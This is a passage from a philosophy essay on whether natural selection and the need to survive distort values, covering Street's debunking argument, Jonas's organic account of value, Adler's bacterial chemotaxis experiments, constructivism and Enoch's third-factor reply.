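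A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves her barbed sting in its skin and dies of the wound, but she protects a nest full of close relatives. Some strains of *E. coli* make a toxin that kills competing bacteria, and a cell releases it by bursting. The neighbours that benefit are often its clones, with a relatedness close to 1. Some bacteria may therefore have evolved to destroy themselves, although the organic account uses the bacterium as its model of a being that works to stay in existence.

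### Breeding and growing old

Reproduction routinely kills some animals. Pacific salmon stop feeding when they enter fresh water, swim upstream on stored energy, spawn and die within weeks. Male antechinuses, which are small Australian marsupials, mate so intensely during a short season that stress hormones wreck their immune systems, and nearly all die before their young are born. Many female octopuses stop eating while they guard their eggs and die around the time the eggs hatch.

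Salmon that die after spawning could have lived longer without the reproductive programme that natural selection gave them. When biologists castrated young kokanee, a freshwater form of sockeye salmon, some lived well past the age at which they would normally have spawned and died.

The point also applies to animals that breed repeatedly, as ageing shows. In the 1950s Peter Medawar and George Williams argued that selection weakens with age, because accidents, predators and disease kill many animals before they are old. Suppose an animal has an even chance of surviving each year and produces one offspring on every birthday it reaches. Its expected total is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, or one. Now suppose a gene raises its output on the first birthday by a tenth but kills it just after the tenth. The gain is a tenth of a half, or 0.05. The loss is all its expected offspring from the eleventh birthday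 on, which is only about 0.001 because so few animals live that long. Selection would favour the gene, although it would kill every carrier that reached its tenth birthday. Tom Kirkwood later added that bodies have limited energy to divide between repair and reproduction, so selection will not favour repairing a body well enough to last indefinitely. He called this the disposable soma theory, where "soma" means the body apart from the egg and sperm cells.

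Ageing isn't a value, but the reasoning about it also applies to motives. Selection would favour a taste for dangerous fights in young males if the winners had many more offspring, even if the taste shortened their lives on average.

### Distortion without moral truth

Selection can therefore favor a pull that leads an organism out of the range in which it can live. If "distorted" means out of line with the organism's own viability, then selection has distorted some values. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether there are independent moral truths, because an observer can see whether the salmon dies.

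Selection can distort values by the standard of the organism's own survival, but this is a different charge from Street's and doesn't support hers. If a farmer gives her last water to her three children and dies, her love for them is distorted by this standard. Few people would call it morally distorted, or think she would have seen the matter more clearly if she had kept the water. Some of the values that selection has bent furthest from self-preservation are ones that people admire most. Judged only by his own survival, a man who steals his neighbour's water to stay alive has undistorted values.

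This is also a problem for the organic account. If every value descends from the wish to continue, the farmer's sacrifice looks like a malfunction. Defenders of the account can accept this result, or say, as Jonas did, that living creatures value things other than continuing to exist. They can also deny that the salmon's drive to spawn is one of its values, and treat it as a mechanism that acts on the fish from outside. But the drive moves the fish in the same way as hunger does, and hunger is a central example in the organic account of an organism's concern for itself.

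### Bacteria that swim towards useless sugar

The best-known illustration of the organic account is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it. In 1969 the American biochemist Julius Adler reported experiments on whether bacteria detect that a chemical is usable. Most researchers then assumed that a bacterium senses the energy it gets from a chemical, which would mean it could not be attracted to one it could not use.

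Adler pushed a fine glass tube of some chemical into a drop of liquid full of *E. coli*. After an hour he took out the tube, washed the outside, spread the contents on a plate and counted the colonies that had grown by the next day. A tube of glucose at the best concentration drew in about 187,000 bacteria. Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*, reproduce the pages where Adler describes this method.

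Adler then tested two mutant strains that could not use galactose, a sugar that normally attracts and feeds *E. coli*. One had a fault in each of the three genes for the enzymes that break galactose down, and the other lacked all three genes. Both swam strongly towards galactose. Conversely, *E. coli* can live on glycerol but was not attracted to it. Serine, an amino acid, attracted the bacteria strongly, while pyruvate, which they make from serine and burn readily, did not. Adler concluded that extensive metabolism of a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction. The bacteria detect the chemicals themselves, using receptors.

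On this evidence, the bacterium's attraction to the sugar depends on its inherited sensory system and not on what the sugar does for it now. The mutants could not digest galactose, but they still had receptors for it that were presumably useful to their ancestors, which could. The attraction did not benefit the mutants, although it may have done them little harm. An animal that likes sweetener makes the same sort of error. Because a mutation caused the mismatch, the experiments do not show selection favouring a fatal attraction, as it does in salmon. They do show that an organism can evaluate its surroundings by a standard that its own metabolism does not set or correct.

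Biologists long considered Adler's result settled for bacterial chemotaxis (movement guided by chemicals). *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) sets out evidence that it is incomplete. In another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, chemicals that resemble food but cannot be metabolised do not attract. Blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops movement towards that attractant but not towards others, and chemicals that support growth better attract more strongly. Later work on *E. coli* found movement towards glycerol at concentrations similar to those at which Adler had found none.

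Egbert and his co-authors, including Di Paolo, who introduced adaptivity, built a simulation to see how much a bacterium could do without sensors. Each simulated cell lives on a flat square with patches of resources and has a very simple metabolism, in which a catalyst uses energy to turn raw material into more of the same catalyst, leaving waste behind. The catalyst also decays, so without supplies the metabolism stops. The cell is always either running in a straight line or tumbling, which leaves it facing in a random direction. Its chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst inside it, so a well-fed cell tumbles more or less on the spot, while a starving one keeps running until it comes across something better.

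This mechanism was enough for the simulated cells to find and stay near resources, and the model reproduced some effects seen in real bacteria. Egbert and colleagues describe the mechanism as an ongoing evaluation of the environment that takes into account the cell's whole situation. A cell that already has plenty is not drawn to more, and a chemical that does nothing for its metabolism does not keep it nearby. The researchers' rule for tumbling guarantees much of this behaviour. They offer the model as a proof of concept and leave open how likely real bacteria are to use this mechanism.

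The model has no receptors, so it cannot show whether metabolism is a better guide than inherited sensors. Egbert (2013) compared the two in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, again using a minimal simulated metabolism. He found that simulated cells responding only to their environment and those responding only to their metabolism each failed to prolong their survival in certain situations. A simple switch between the two responses was enough to combine them. There is evidence that *E. coli* and *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* have both kinds of mechanism.

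Receptors and metabolism would each probably fail as the only basis for an organism's values. A receptor cannot register that its cell has lost the ability to digest what it detects. Metabolism reflects what is happening to the cell now, so it may give no warning of a danger further off. An organism that valued things only by their present effect on its metabolism would avoid the errors of inherited tastes, but it would also lack the useful responses that natural selection had built into its receptors.

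Metabolism can give an organism evaluations that it did not inherit. *Behavioral metabolution* describes simulated cells that come across a compound their ancestors never used. If the compound activates a new metabolic pathway, the change in metabolism immediately alters the cell's behaviour. This works as an evaluation of the compound, even though no earlier generation was selected for liking it. This result is probably the best support in biology for the enactivists' claim that organisms generate values of their own, though it comes from simulation. Selection still affects which kinds of metabolism exist, and which links between metabolism and movement.

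### Survival as a poor standard

Jonas would have rejected viability as the measure of an organism's values. He asked "duration of what?", a question Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020) explain in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology*. Animals evolved perception and emotion as means of survival, but seeing and feeling then became part of the life they were trying to preserve. Jonas wrote that life "employs means which modify the end and themselves become part of it". Each new capacity also brings its own needs, so an animal that can move and desire has to satisfy more than its metabolic needs.

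Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux answer Paul Ricœur, a French philosopher who thought that Hans Jonas's biology could show only that life is interested in its own continuation, and so could not be a sufficient foundation for ethics. They reply that, on Jonas's view, an organism stays alive by continually going beyond its present condition rather than merely keeping itself unchanged. Jonas's ethics has the same structure, since he held that we have a duty to ensure both that human beings exist in the future and that they keep the capacity to be truly human.

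On this view, the farmer's love for her children is part of the life she has, not a faulty means of self-preservation, even though parental love may have spread because it produced descendants. A version of her who felt nothing for them would have survived as something less. This accounts well for her sacrifice, but it leaves Street's first premise intact, because that premise is about what caused our values. If an emotion becomes part of an organism's end because selection supplied it as a means, then selection has had even more influence on what the organism values.

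The reply also makes it harder to call any evolved motive distorted. Hostility to strangers, for example, may have begun as a means of survival and become part of how people live and feel. Jonas would need some way to tell the means that enrich a life from those that spoil it, and becoming part of the end can't be the test, because both kinds do.

### Natural drift

Other enactivists question how much selection explains. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch proposed that evolution is a process of natural drift. Later enactivists mostly did not pursue the idea, but Rolla and Figueiredo have tried to revive it in *Bringing forth a world, literally*. They warn against confusing it with genetic drift.

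Varela and his co-authors criticized adaptationism, the view that natural selection is the main cause of evolutionary change and tends to fit organisms to an environment that exists independently of them. They suggested thinking of selection as proscribing rather than prescribing, meaning that it rules out whatever cannot survive and reproduce but does not pick the best of the many ways of living that remain. They borrowed the word "satisficing", which means settling for what is good enough. Which viable forms appear then depends on other things, including how bodies develop, the fact that one gene affects many traits, and the history of the lineage. Organisms also change their environments, as beavers and earthworms do, and their descendants inherit the result. Rolla and Figueiredo extend this to human institutions, which alter the conditions under which later generations live.

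If the theory of natural drift is right, selection only set limits on our values, rather than fixing them in detail as a strict adaptationist reading Street might suppose. Street's list of common judgements and their reversals fits this quite well, because such limits are enough to explain why no population lives by the ruinous reversals. They are less able to explain how much more weight parents give to their children's interests than to a stranger's, or why people forgive some injuries and not others. Within the limits, people's values might owe much more to culture and reflection than Street supposes.

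Natural drift, if true, would narrow Street's first premise but leave its core in place. It is less clear that this would help the realist, because Street would ask how causes other than selection are connected to the truth, and "the history of the lineage" is not a promising answer.

Selection may also do more than rule out unviable forms. Suppose one person in a thousand carries an inherited trait that gives its carriers 1 per cent more children than everyone else, and that people with and without the trait are both viable. In a large population, with simple inheritance and a constant advantage, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers would grow about 21,000-fold over a thousand generations (1.01 to the power of 1,000), so carriers would outnumber the rest by about twenty to one. Selection of this kind depends on differences between viable forms. Varela and his co-authors could answer that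 advantages rarely stay constant for so long, since organisms keep altering the conditions that produce them. That is a fair point about many traits, but it is weaker for parental care, as Koon's exception for mothers' affection suggests.

Viability and fitness also remain distinct under natural drift, which requires organisms both to survive and to reproduce. A salmon that lives long enough to spawn meets both requirements, even if spawning kills it, whereas salmon that preserved themselves and never spawned would leave no descendants.

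### Reproduction in the organic account

Jonas made metabolism central to his biology and said very little about reproduction. In *Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, a sympathetic study of Jonas, Farrell (2010) treats this as a real gap because Jonas later modelled political responsibility on parenthood. Around 1970, the philosopher Leon Kass put the objection to Jonas after one of Kass's students, Jeff Weiss, had raised it in class.

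According to Kass, Jonas called it the most serious and powerful objection anyone had made. He gave two explanations for leaving out reproduction. First, an individual does not need to reproduce to be alive, since a sterile and celibate creature is alive, and so is the last member of a species on a desert island. Second, he admitted that when he wrote the book he was still too influenced by Heidegger, who saw life mainly as a lonely project in the face of death.

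The explanation about the sterile creature is correct as far as it goes, and it shows exactly where viability and fitness differ. The admission about Heidegger matters more, because it suggests that the organic account treats self-preservation as basic partly out of philosophical habit rather than for biological reasons. Jonas never rewrote the book. Farrell finds the start of a correction in Jonas's later essay on economics, which derives need and self-interest from metabolism and responsibility from reproduction. Jonas says there would hardly be any economic life without care for offspring. His main book on ethics gives the newborn child a central place, because the child already exists but cannot survive unless somebody looks after it.

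Adding reproduction to the organic account would make the farmer's care for her children as basic as her thirst. But it would also bring the account closer to Street's, because caring for offspring is among the things that selection affects most directly. According to Farrell, Jonas argued that evolutionary biology had become one-sided in treating the body as something the germ line uses and discards. Jonas held that neither the germ line nor the individual should come first, because the germ line continues only if particular individuals survive and thrive, and individuals are what they are only because of what they inherited. This is reasonable as biology, but it doesn't settle what is good for the individual when breeding will kill it.

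One answer is to use fitness, rather than the individual's survival, as the standard of value. In *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, Felis argues that the fitness benefits and costs of an organism's circumstances and activities effectively make up what is of intrinsic value and disvalue to it. Kin selection, reciprocal altruism and selection between groups extend this value to certain other organisms. In humans, he thinks, cultural selection extends it in some respect to every other person, and he uses this as a starting point for ethics. He says that an evolved instinct for fairness would not by itself show that fairness is good. His argument depends on first establishing what is valuable to each human being, as he thinks Aristotle, Kant and Mill each tried to do.

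If an organism's good is defined as reproductive success, the salmon faces no conflict between surviving and reproducing. Spawning is good for it because it has offspring, even though it dies. Evolved motives could then be distorted only when they no longer serve fitness, for instance because the environment has changed.

Measuring how well a life goes by reproductive fitness leads to strange conclusions about people. A man who fathered three hundred children through a sperm bank and never met them would have done extraordinarily well. A woman who chose to have no children, and spent a long life on work and friends she loved, would have done badly unless her work helped her relatives breed. Yet she need not be mistaken about anything. Fitness measures how many copies of an organism's genes to expect, and it is hard to see why that number should matter to her if she does not care about it.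 Felis can reply that cultural selection has extended what is valuable to her beyond her own descendants. But if culture can do that, the value of her life no longer depends on her own reproductive success, and something other than her genes' prospects has to explain why her friendships are good for her.

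## What the values are supposed to be distorted from

The woman who chose friends over children has distorted values only if reproductive success is what makes a life good. Something can be distorted only in comparison with a standard. The Mercator map distorts Greenland because it shows the island as about the size of Africa, which is really fourteen times larger. If Greenland had no area except the one each map gave it, no map could get it wrong. So anyone who thinks the need to survive has distorted human values has to say what undistorted values would be like.

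Realists can compare our values with truths that are independent of all attitudes. The organic account suggests comparing them with the organism's own viability. Antirealists can compare each of a person's values with her other values, once she has brought them into reflective equilibrium. The farmer's wish to put her own family first may count as distorted under one of these standards and sound under another.

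### Truths independent of all attitudes

Realists accept that some moral truths depend on attitudes in one sense. Street points out that if Hitler had valued peace and human rights, it would be false that he was morally depraved. But given what he did value, realists think he was depraved regardless of what anyone, including Hitler, thinks about it. Street calls this independence from anyone's view "stance-independence", a term borrowed from the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau.

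For a realist, a value is distorted if it departs from the independent truth, however well it fits the rest of a person's outlook. The farmer might give each of her children three times as much water as each of her neighbours' children, and be able to defend this by appealing to her other beliefs. She is still wrong if the truth is that all the children should get the same amount.

Whether survival pressures have caused such errors depends on how selection is related to the truth. Street holds that a realist who sees no relation must regard selection as a purely distorting influence. This criticism is weaker than the one of the Mercator map, because surveyors have measured Greenland and we know which way the map errs and by how much, while nobody has a separate measurement of the farmer's fair share. If selection shaped her values independently of the truth, she has a reason to distrust them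 but does not know which way to correct them.

Selection also has no special place among the causes of our values. Street says at the end of her paper that her dilemma is not distinctly Darwinian. A similar one arises for any cause that influenced our values so much that a realist who calls it distorting ends up a sceptic, if there is a better scientific explanation of its influence than that it tracked the truth. Suppose historians showed that the farmer got most of her values from her church, and that the church had taught whatever suited the local landowners. A realist would then face the same problem about the landowners' influence as about the influence of predators and famines. Someone who had never been under any pressure to survive would also have got her values from somewhere, and the realist would have to ask whether that source tracked the truth.

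### The organism's own viability

If the standard is viability, the salmon's drive to spawn is distorted, because spawning kills the fish. But such drives come from competition to leave descendants, not from the individual's own need to stay alive. That need mostly directs values toward what keeps the individual alive, as when thirst makes the farmer want water. So by this standard, the claim that the need to survive distorts our values is nearly backwards.

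It is also hard to say why viability should be the standard for a person's values. A prisoner might refuse food until the authorities release her friends, knowing that starvation is steadily bringing her body towards the limit of what it can stand. Judged by viability, her values are badly distorted. But she could agree with her doctor about every medical fact and still ask why those facts should decide what she ought to care about. A defender of the organic account could answer that her life is good for her whether or not she cares about it or, on a different theory of value, that it is good for her because at some level she does care about it.

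### The person's other attitudes

Constructivists hold that a value judgement is true for a person if it would survive scrutiny by her other value judgements, so they can call a value distorted without appealing to an independent moral truth. On their view, a distorted value is one that the person holds now but would give up in reflective equilibrium. Street's example is a man who thinks that a person's membership of an "out-group" is a reason to treat that person worse. If this judgement conflicts with his other values and he would drop it on reflection, it is mistaken.

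Suppose the farmer has been washing clothes in well water while the neighbours' children go thirsty. She believes that parents should put their own children first, but also that any child's thirst is bad and matters more than clean clothes. If she compares these beliefs, she may well keep the first, perhaps with some limits, but she can't justify the washing, because she ranks thirst above clean clothes. She may therefore find no fault with the partiality that an evolutionary debunker would suspect first.

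Survival pressures can cause distortions of this kind. Selection favoured each tendency for its effects on reproduction, whether or not the tendencies would agree with one another on reflection. Someone may therefore have inherited both sympathy for any crying child and coldness towards outsiders. The conflict, rather than the evolutionary origin, makes one of them a mistake, just as a conflict between two customs or two lessons from school would. A judgement can come straight from selection without being mistaken. Street mentions the judgement that it is bad to break one's bones. Selection explains why we make this judgement, and the judgement fits nearly everything else we care about.

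This standard can't rule out all of a person's values at once, because it tests each value against the others. An antirealist can accept that selection distorted particular values, but the claim that it distorted human values in general makes sense only relative to a standard outside those values.

### Is a long life good for Ann?

The organic account explains what is good for a bacterium by facts about its metabolism. This makes it look like what Street calls value naturalism, the view that evaluative facts are identical with certain natural facts, or consist of them, as water is H₂O. But value naturalists disagree about whether our attitudes help determine which natural facts are the evaluative ones, and Street counts as realists only those who say our attitudes play no part.

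Street explains the difference between realism and antirealism with an imaginary woman called Ann. According to a theory by the philosopher Peter Railton, a person's good is roughly whatever she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. If a fully informed Ann would want herself to want a long life, then a long life is part of her good. If her attitudes change enough, it stops being part of her good. Street classes this theory as antirealist because a change in Ann's attitudes can change what is good for her. A realist would say that a long life is good for Ann even if she doesn't care about it and wouldn't however much she knew.

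Much of what Weber and Varela write supports the realist reading. They judge whatever affects an organism by how it bears on the organism's self-maintenance, and what maintains Ann does not depend on her opinion. They add that an organism's purposes are "objective not in an absolute sense", but only insofar as the organism is a centre that organises matter into a living being and its world. This makes value relative to the organism, but not dependent on its attitudes. Chocolate, for example, is poisonous to dogs whether or not they like it.

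On this reading, the organic account faces Street's dilemma again, because its defenders have to say how they know which natural facts are the evaluative ones. Street asks how naturalists such as Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink propose to discover these "natural-normative identities", as she calls them. Their method is reflective equilibrium, starting from the value judgements we are surest of.

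A salmon's good could consist in staying viable, leaving as many descendants as possible, or having pleasant rather than unpleasant feelings, if it has any. A biologist can measure how long the fish lives and how many young it leaves, and can report when the two diverge, but no measurement can establish which of these candidates is the fish's good. To choose, we have to rely on our own sense of what is good for a creature, and most of us would probably choose staying alive. But the judgement that survival counts in favour of something is first on Street's list of judgements that selection would have given us whether or not they were true. If selection had nothing to do with the truth about what a creature's good consists in, our sense that it consists in survival is very weak evidence that it does.

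The realist can instead say that selection made our ancestors able to detect which natural facts are evaluative. Street finds this even less credible than the ordinary tracking account. An ancestor who dreaded dying and knew that a berry was poisonous already had all she needed to leave it alone. Also knowing that her death was identical with something bad would not have made her any safer.

A naturalist might answer that chemists discovered that water is H₂O by reasoning from observation, without having evolved an ability to detect identities. This is a fair reply to the demand for a special ability, but chemists began with mostly accurate observations of water, whereas the organic naturalist begins with the judgement under suspicion and needs some reason to trust it. Philosophers who offer third-factor replies assume that survival is good and try to show that this assumption is legitimate.

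Street also rejects a compromise that philosophers call "rigidifying". A defender of the organic account could propose that our actual attitudes fix the word "good" to refer to whatever keeps an organism going. Then a long life would be good for Ann even if everyone, including Ann, came to despise long lives. Now imagine a community that admires glory and whose members mostly die young and content. Their attitudes fix *their* word "good" to refer to glory. When they argue with us about whether a long, dull life is good, the two sides mean different things by "good", and neither is mistaken. So rigidifying lets the organic naturalist sound like a realist, but it provides no argument that the glory-seekers have any reason to accept.

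### Attitudes or metabolism

The organic account escapes the dilemma if things are valuable because an organism values them. There are then no independent truths about value from which selection could have distorted the organism's values. Antirealists can leave it to scientists to explain how people acquired their attitudes, and accept whatever explanation they find.

Street ends her paper with a short history of value. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she says. Then living things began to value, and they did so because creatures that valued certain things tended to survive, not because they had recognised anything. Weber and Varela similarly hold that an organism brings value into the world by keeping itself in existence. All three deny that value already existed for organisms to notice.

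Street uses this history to answer an old question, whether we value things because they are valuable or they are valuable because we value them. She takes a position between the two. Valuing came first, but once there were creatures with complicated systems of values, they could value something because they recognised its value. A farmer's son might plan to cut down an old orchard, then come to see that it holds most of what he loves about the place. By the standard of his own attitudes taken together, the orchard was already valuable before he noticed. Its value is independent of what he happens to think at the moment but not of everything he values, so Street calls this independence modest.

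But Street and the enactivists disagree about the source of value. For Street, it is an attitude, which in the simplest animals is a primitive conscious push or pull towards some behaviour. For Weber and Varela, it is the organism's self-production, which creates a point of view from which things are good or bad. Street contrasts hard-wired mechanisms like the Venus flytrap's with conscious valuing, whereas on Weber and Varela's account an insect has value for the plant because the plant lives partly on insects.

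Street's account and the organic account also give survival different roles. On Street's account, survival is a filter that explains why the creatures alive today value food and children, but it is not part of what valuing is. A creature that valued only shiny stones would still have brought some value into the world, though it would have starved. On the organic account, that creature would already have valued its food through its metabolism, even if it cared only about the stones.

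Whether value depends on attitudes or on metabolism also matters in some human cases. A patient in a permanent coma may still digest food and heal wounds. If metabolism is enough for value, nourishment is still good for him, but if value requires attitudes, nourishment is good for him only if the attitudes he had before the coma still count. A being that cared about things but had no metabolism would be a source of value on Street's theory but not on Weber and Varela's.

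The organic account could be combined with antirealism by treating the organism's "Yes!" to its own existence as an attitude that every living being shares. Jonas's remark, quoted by Weber and Varela, that life declares itself a value "in wishing itself to continue" suggests something like this. But this attitude could not take part in reflection. The hunger striker can weigh her friends' freedom against her fear of death, and either might give way, but her metabolism will go on extracting what it can from her tissues whatever she concludes. If its "Yes!" always takes precedence, the theory is again the realist view that her survival is good whatever she thinks. If her considered judgement can overrule it, metabolism may explain how she came to have values, but it has no authority over them.

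### Jonas's step from life to duty

Weber and Varela are mainly concerned with what is valuable for each organism. Jonas went further in his main book on ethics, *The Imperative of Responsibility* (first published in German in 1979), where he tried to show that our duty to future generations is objective. Chernilo (2017) follows the argument closely in *Responsibility*.

1. Every living being acts to stay in existence, and so treats its own life as good.
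2. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and a world that contains purposes is better than one without any.
3. If something good in itself can exist, it ought to exist.
4. Human beings have the power to destroy or protect the conditions of life, and they are able to take responsibility for it. Therefore the duty falls on them.

Jonas supports the second step with a version of his argument that nobody can argue against purposes without having one, which he calls "the paradox of a purpose-denying purpose". He concludes that we have to accept as an axiom that purpose is superior to purposelessness. For the last step, he says that merely being capable of responsibility is enough to make someone responsible. His model is the care of a newborn child, where the parent has a duty and feels it at the same moment. He describes this care as "so spontaneous that it needs no invoking the moral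 law".

Jonas knew that this looks like a well-known fallacy. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals pass from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining how the second follows from the first. Farrell, who defends Jonas on this point, calls the supposed gap between facts and values "Hume's Guillotine".

In Chernilo's account, Jonas answers that the gap appears only if we assume that nature is inert. If nature contains beings for whom their own lives are a value, then value is already among the facts. This seems right, but it doesn't establish a duty. It is a fact about a mouse that its life is a value for the mouse. To reach a duty, Jonas also needs the claim that the mouse's life is good in a sense that gives somebody else a reason to protect it. A miser values his hoard, but it doesn't follow that the hoard is good in itself or that anyone else ought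 to guard it. In the drought, the farmer can see that her neighbour's life matters to her neighbour and still ask why she should give up any water. Most people think she should, but they are relying on a moral principle that doesn't come from the biology.

The paradox of the purpose-denying purpose does not close the gap either, because people can have purposes and still think it would be no loss if the universe contained none. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, notes that Jonas himself called one of his axioms an *argumentum ad hominem*. In its older sense, the phrase means an argument from what one's opponent already accepts. If Jonas meant it that way, he was claiming less than a proof, since such an argument binds only people who accept its starting point.

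Farrell offers a different defence, arguing that theories such as Kant's and John Stuart Mill's give us principles without goals for them to serve, and that an understanding of the good life drawn from biology could supply those goals. This is a reason to want a theory like Jonas's, but it doesn't show that his derivation works.

Even if it did, Jonas's version of the organic account would be the most exposed to debunking. The duty he defends is objective and binds people who do not care about it, so he cannot avoid the problem by adopting antirealism. According to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, he starts from human experience and reasons back to purposes in nature. An essay on VoegelinView reports the philosopher Lawrence Vogel's view that Jonas derived his understanding of being from an "intuitive certainty". The essay connects this certainty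 with a passage in which Jonas says that all sentient and conscious existence implicitly affirms itself.

Street would ask where the certainty came from. Creatures that found life worth affirming left more descendants than those that did not, and they would have done so whether or not life is good in itself. Parental care is one of the clearest cases of a feeling that selection explains. Farrell points out that the parent's feeling coincides with the objective duty, but this is the kind of coincidence that Street thinks realists cannot explain. Farrell himself writes that nature, through chance, gives living creatures the purpose of struggling and surviving as part of the struggle to survive, and a debunker could agree.

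Jonas could reply that selection works only on beings that already maintain and reproduce themselves, so self-maintenance came before selection and cannot be a product of it in the way that parental love is. This is a good point about the first cells, but Jonas needs to defend the human judgement that their activity was good in itself, and that judgement arose billions of years later in a species shaped by selection. He could also reply that his conclusion, a duty to future people, goes well beyond anything selection would favour, since no gene spread because its carriers worried about people who would be born a thousand years later. This does show that the duty is not just an instinct. But Jonas reaches it by extending the care that parents feel for a baby to all future generations, so its authority still depends on the authority of that feeling.

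### Coherent cruelty

If antirealism is true, the organic account can explain the origin of value without the worry that selection missed the truth about it. People can still be wrong about particular values, even many of them. But on this view, a whole set of values cannot be wrong if it is consistent and rests on no factual error.

Street's examples show how different our values might have been if we had evolved differently. She imagines people who had evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not their own, or more like social insects. The insect-like people would feel an overwhelming pull to serve the community, and would see their own survival as good only to the extent that it was useful to the community. Charles Darwin similarly suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people were reared like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their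 brothers.

If the insect-like people had reflected fully and found no conflict among their values, a constructivist would have to accept that their judgements were true for them and ours true for us, and that neither set was a distortion of the other. The verdict is different if the standard is viability, since a woman who starves because the community has no more use for her is acting against the conditions of her own life. The same is true of the lion-like people, except that the victims would be the children. If both parents sincerely judged that the killing was called for, and still did after full reflection, they would have made no mistake by the only standard that constructivism recognises. David Lewis, whose theory of value Street counts as antirealist, accepted this kind of result. He wrote that if we had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, there is a good sense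 in which we could truly have called them values.

In 1999 Allan Gibbard described a character he called an "ideally coherent Caligula", after the Roman emperor. This character aims solely to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the relevant facts, reasons perfectly and has no other value that conflicts with his cruelty. By the constructivist's standard, he has every reason to go on torturing people, and his values are not distorted, whether they came from natural selection, a brain injury or anything else.

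Some constructivists deny that a Caligula who values torture could be consistent. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, because it is the source of their reasons, and must therefore value humanity in others. If she is right, Caligula has contradicted himself. Street doesn't think that simply valuing something commits a person to any particular values, so she has to accept that a consistent Caligula is possible. A version of Korsgaard's argument based on the needs of living things would face the difficulty Jonas had with the mouse. Caligula must stay alive to keep torturing, so he has a reason to value his own life, but this gives him no reason to value anybody else's.

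Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that an ideally coherent Caligula would indeed have no reason to stop, but that this is less shocking than it sounds. When we hear the case in a sentence or two, we picture a human being, probably the historical emperor. A human torturer almost certainly has other attachments, wants somebody's respect or love, and has false beliefs about his victims. His cruelty would probably not survive full reflection, in which case he is mistaken even by the constructivist's standard. To imagine someone whose cruelty would survive, we have to remove all of these traits, which leaves something more like an alien than a man. Street thinks that once we picture him accurately, it no longer seems obvious that he is overlooking a reason.

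Her theory also leaves everyone else's reasons unchanged. People who care about his victims have excellent reasons, by the standard of their own values, to lock him up. They can accurately call him cruel and dangerous, but they can't truthfully tell him that he has made a mistake.

The reply works well against the worry that constructivism would excuse real tyrants, but it is less convincing about the alien. We might stop calling him mistaken because we have seen that there is nothing for him to be mistaken about, or only because arguing with him is as hopeless as arguing with a shark. A realist will say that we stop only because arguing is hopeless, and that an alien who tortures a child is missing a fact about the child's suffering that does not depend on his psychology or ours. The realist then has to explain how human beings, with the values that selection gave them, came to notice that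 fact.

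## The reply that survival is itself good

Realists can try to explain how people came to notice facts about value without supposing that evolution selected anyone for noticing them. Street thought that evolved values and true values could be connected only if evolution had tracked the truth. In a third-factor reply, a realist argues that the two agree because something else accounts for both. Similarly, a warm spell makes the cherry trees in two neighbouring valleys flower in the same week, although neither valley's trees affect the other's. The usual candidate for the third factor is the goodness of survival.

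### Enoch's pre-established harmony

The philosopher David Enoch holds that truths about what is good, and about what people have reason to do, do not depend on anyone's attitudes and do not cause anything. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, argues that the hardest problem for realists like him is to explain why our beliefs correlate with such truths. His own explanation is evolutionary, and it comes to this:

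1. Survival, or reproductive success, is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection favoured creatures whose value beliefs led them to do what helped them survive and reproduce.
3. An act that promotes something good is itself good to that extent.
4. So the acts that evolution led our ancestors to think good tended to be good, and their beliefs tended to be true.

In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke (2020) illustrate this kind of reply, which they reject, with the belief that it is good to feed one's children. Feeding children keeps them alive, so if survival is good, feeding them is good, and this could not easily have been otherwise. Parents who believed it fed their children, so evolution was bound to favour the belief. Parents therefore believe it, and are right, in any circumstances that could easily have come about. The goodness of feeding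 doesn't have to affect anybody's brain, because the effect of feeding on children's survival both makes it good and explains why parents think it good.

Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony. The phrase comes from Leibniz, who thought that mind and body never act on each other and agree only because God made them to run in step, like two well-made clocks. In Enoch's version, natural selection, rather than God, brings our beliefs about value into line with the truth.

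Enoch's first premise, that survival is good, is modest. Survival need not outweigh other goods, and some evil creatures might be better dead. It could even be good only because it makes other goods possible. Enoch also thinks the correlation he has to explain, between people's moral beliefs and the moral truths, is loose, since realists agree that people make many moral mistakes. If selection gave people a rough start in the right direction, they could improve on it by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies. This would answer Street's point that the tools people use to correct their moral beliefs are themselves contaminated by selection.

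It is still a coincidence that the thing selection promotes is good. Enoch admits this, but he says that he has reduced many coincidences to one, and he doubts that selection could have promoted anything else. He treats the remaining coincidence as a small point against realism, to be weighed with the other points for and against it.

The first premise is more plausible for survival than for reproductive success, which is what selection promotes. Few people would agree that it is even somewhat good for a man to father three hundred children he never meets. This makes no difference for thirst or a fear of cliffs, which serve both survival and reproduction. But where a trait promotes reproduction and endangers survival, as young men's taste for dangerous fights does, Enoch has to argue that leaving descendants is good or concede that selection pushed people's beliefs away from the truth.

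### Skarsaune's argument from pleasure

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, gives a version that avoids this difficulty. He starts from the claim that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for whoever feels it. He then asks what follows if the claim is true and if it is false.

Suppose pleasure is usually good. Selection gave our ancestors a taste for things that helped them reproduce, such as nourishing food, sex, status and their children's welfare. People tend to value what they enjoy, so the things they came to value in this way are usually good, because they are pleasant. Skarsaune denies that this is a tracking account, since evolution did not lead anyone to discover existing goods. It made food pleasant, which both made eating good and led people to value it. If selection had instead given us a taste for grass, eating grass would have been good for us.

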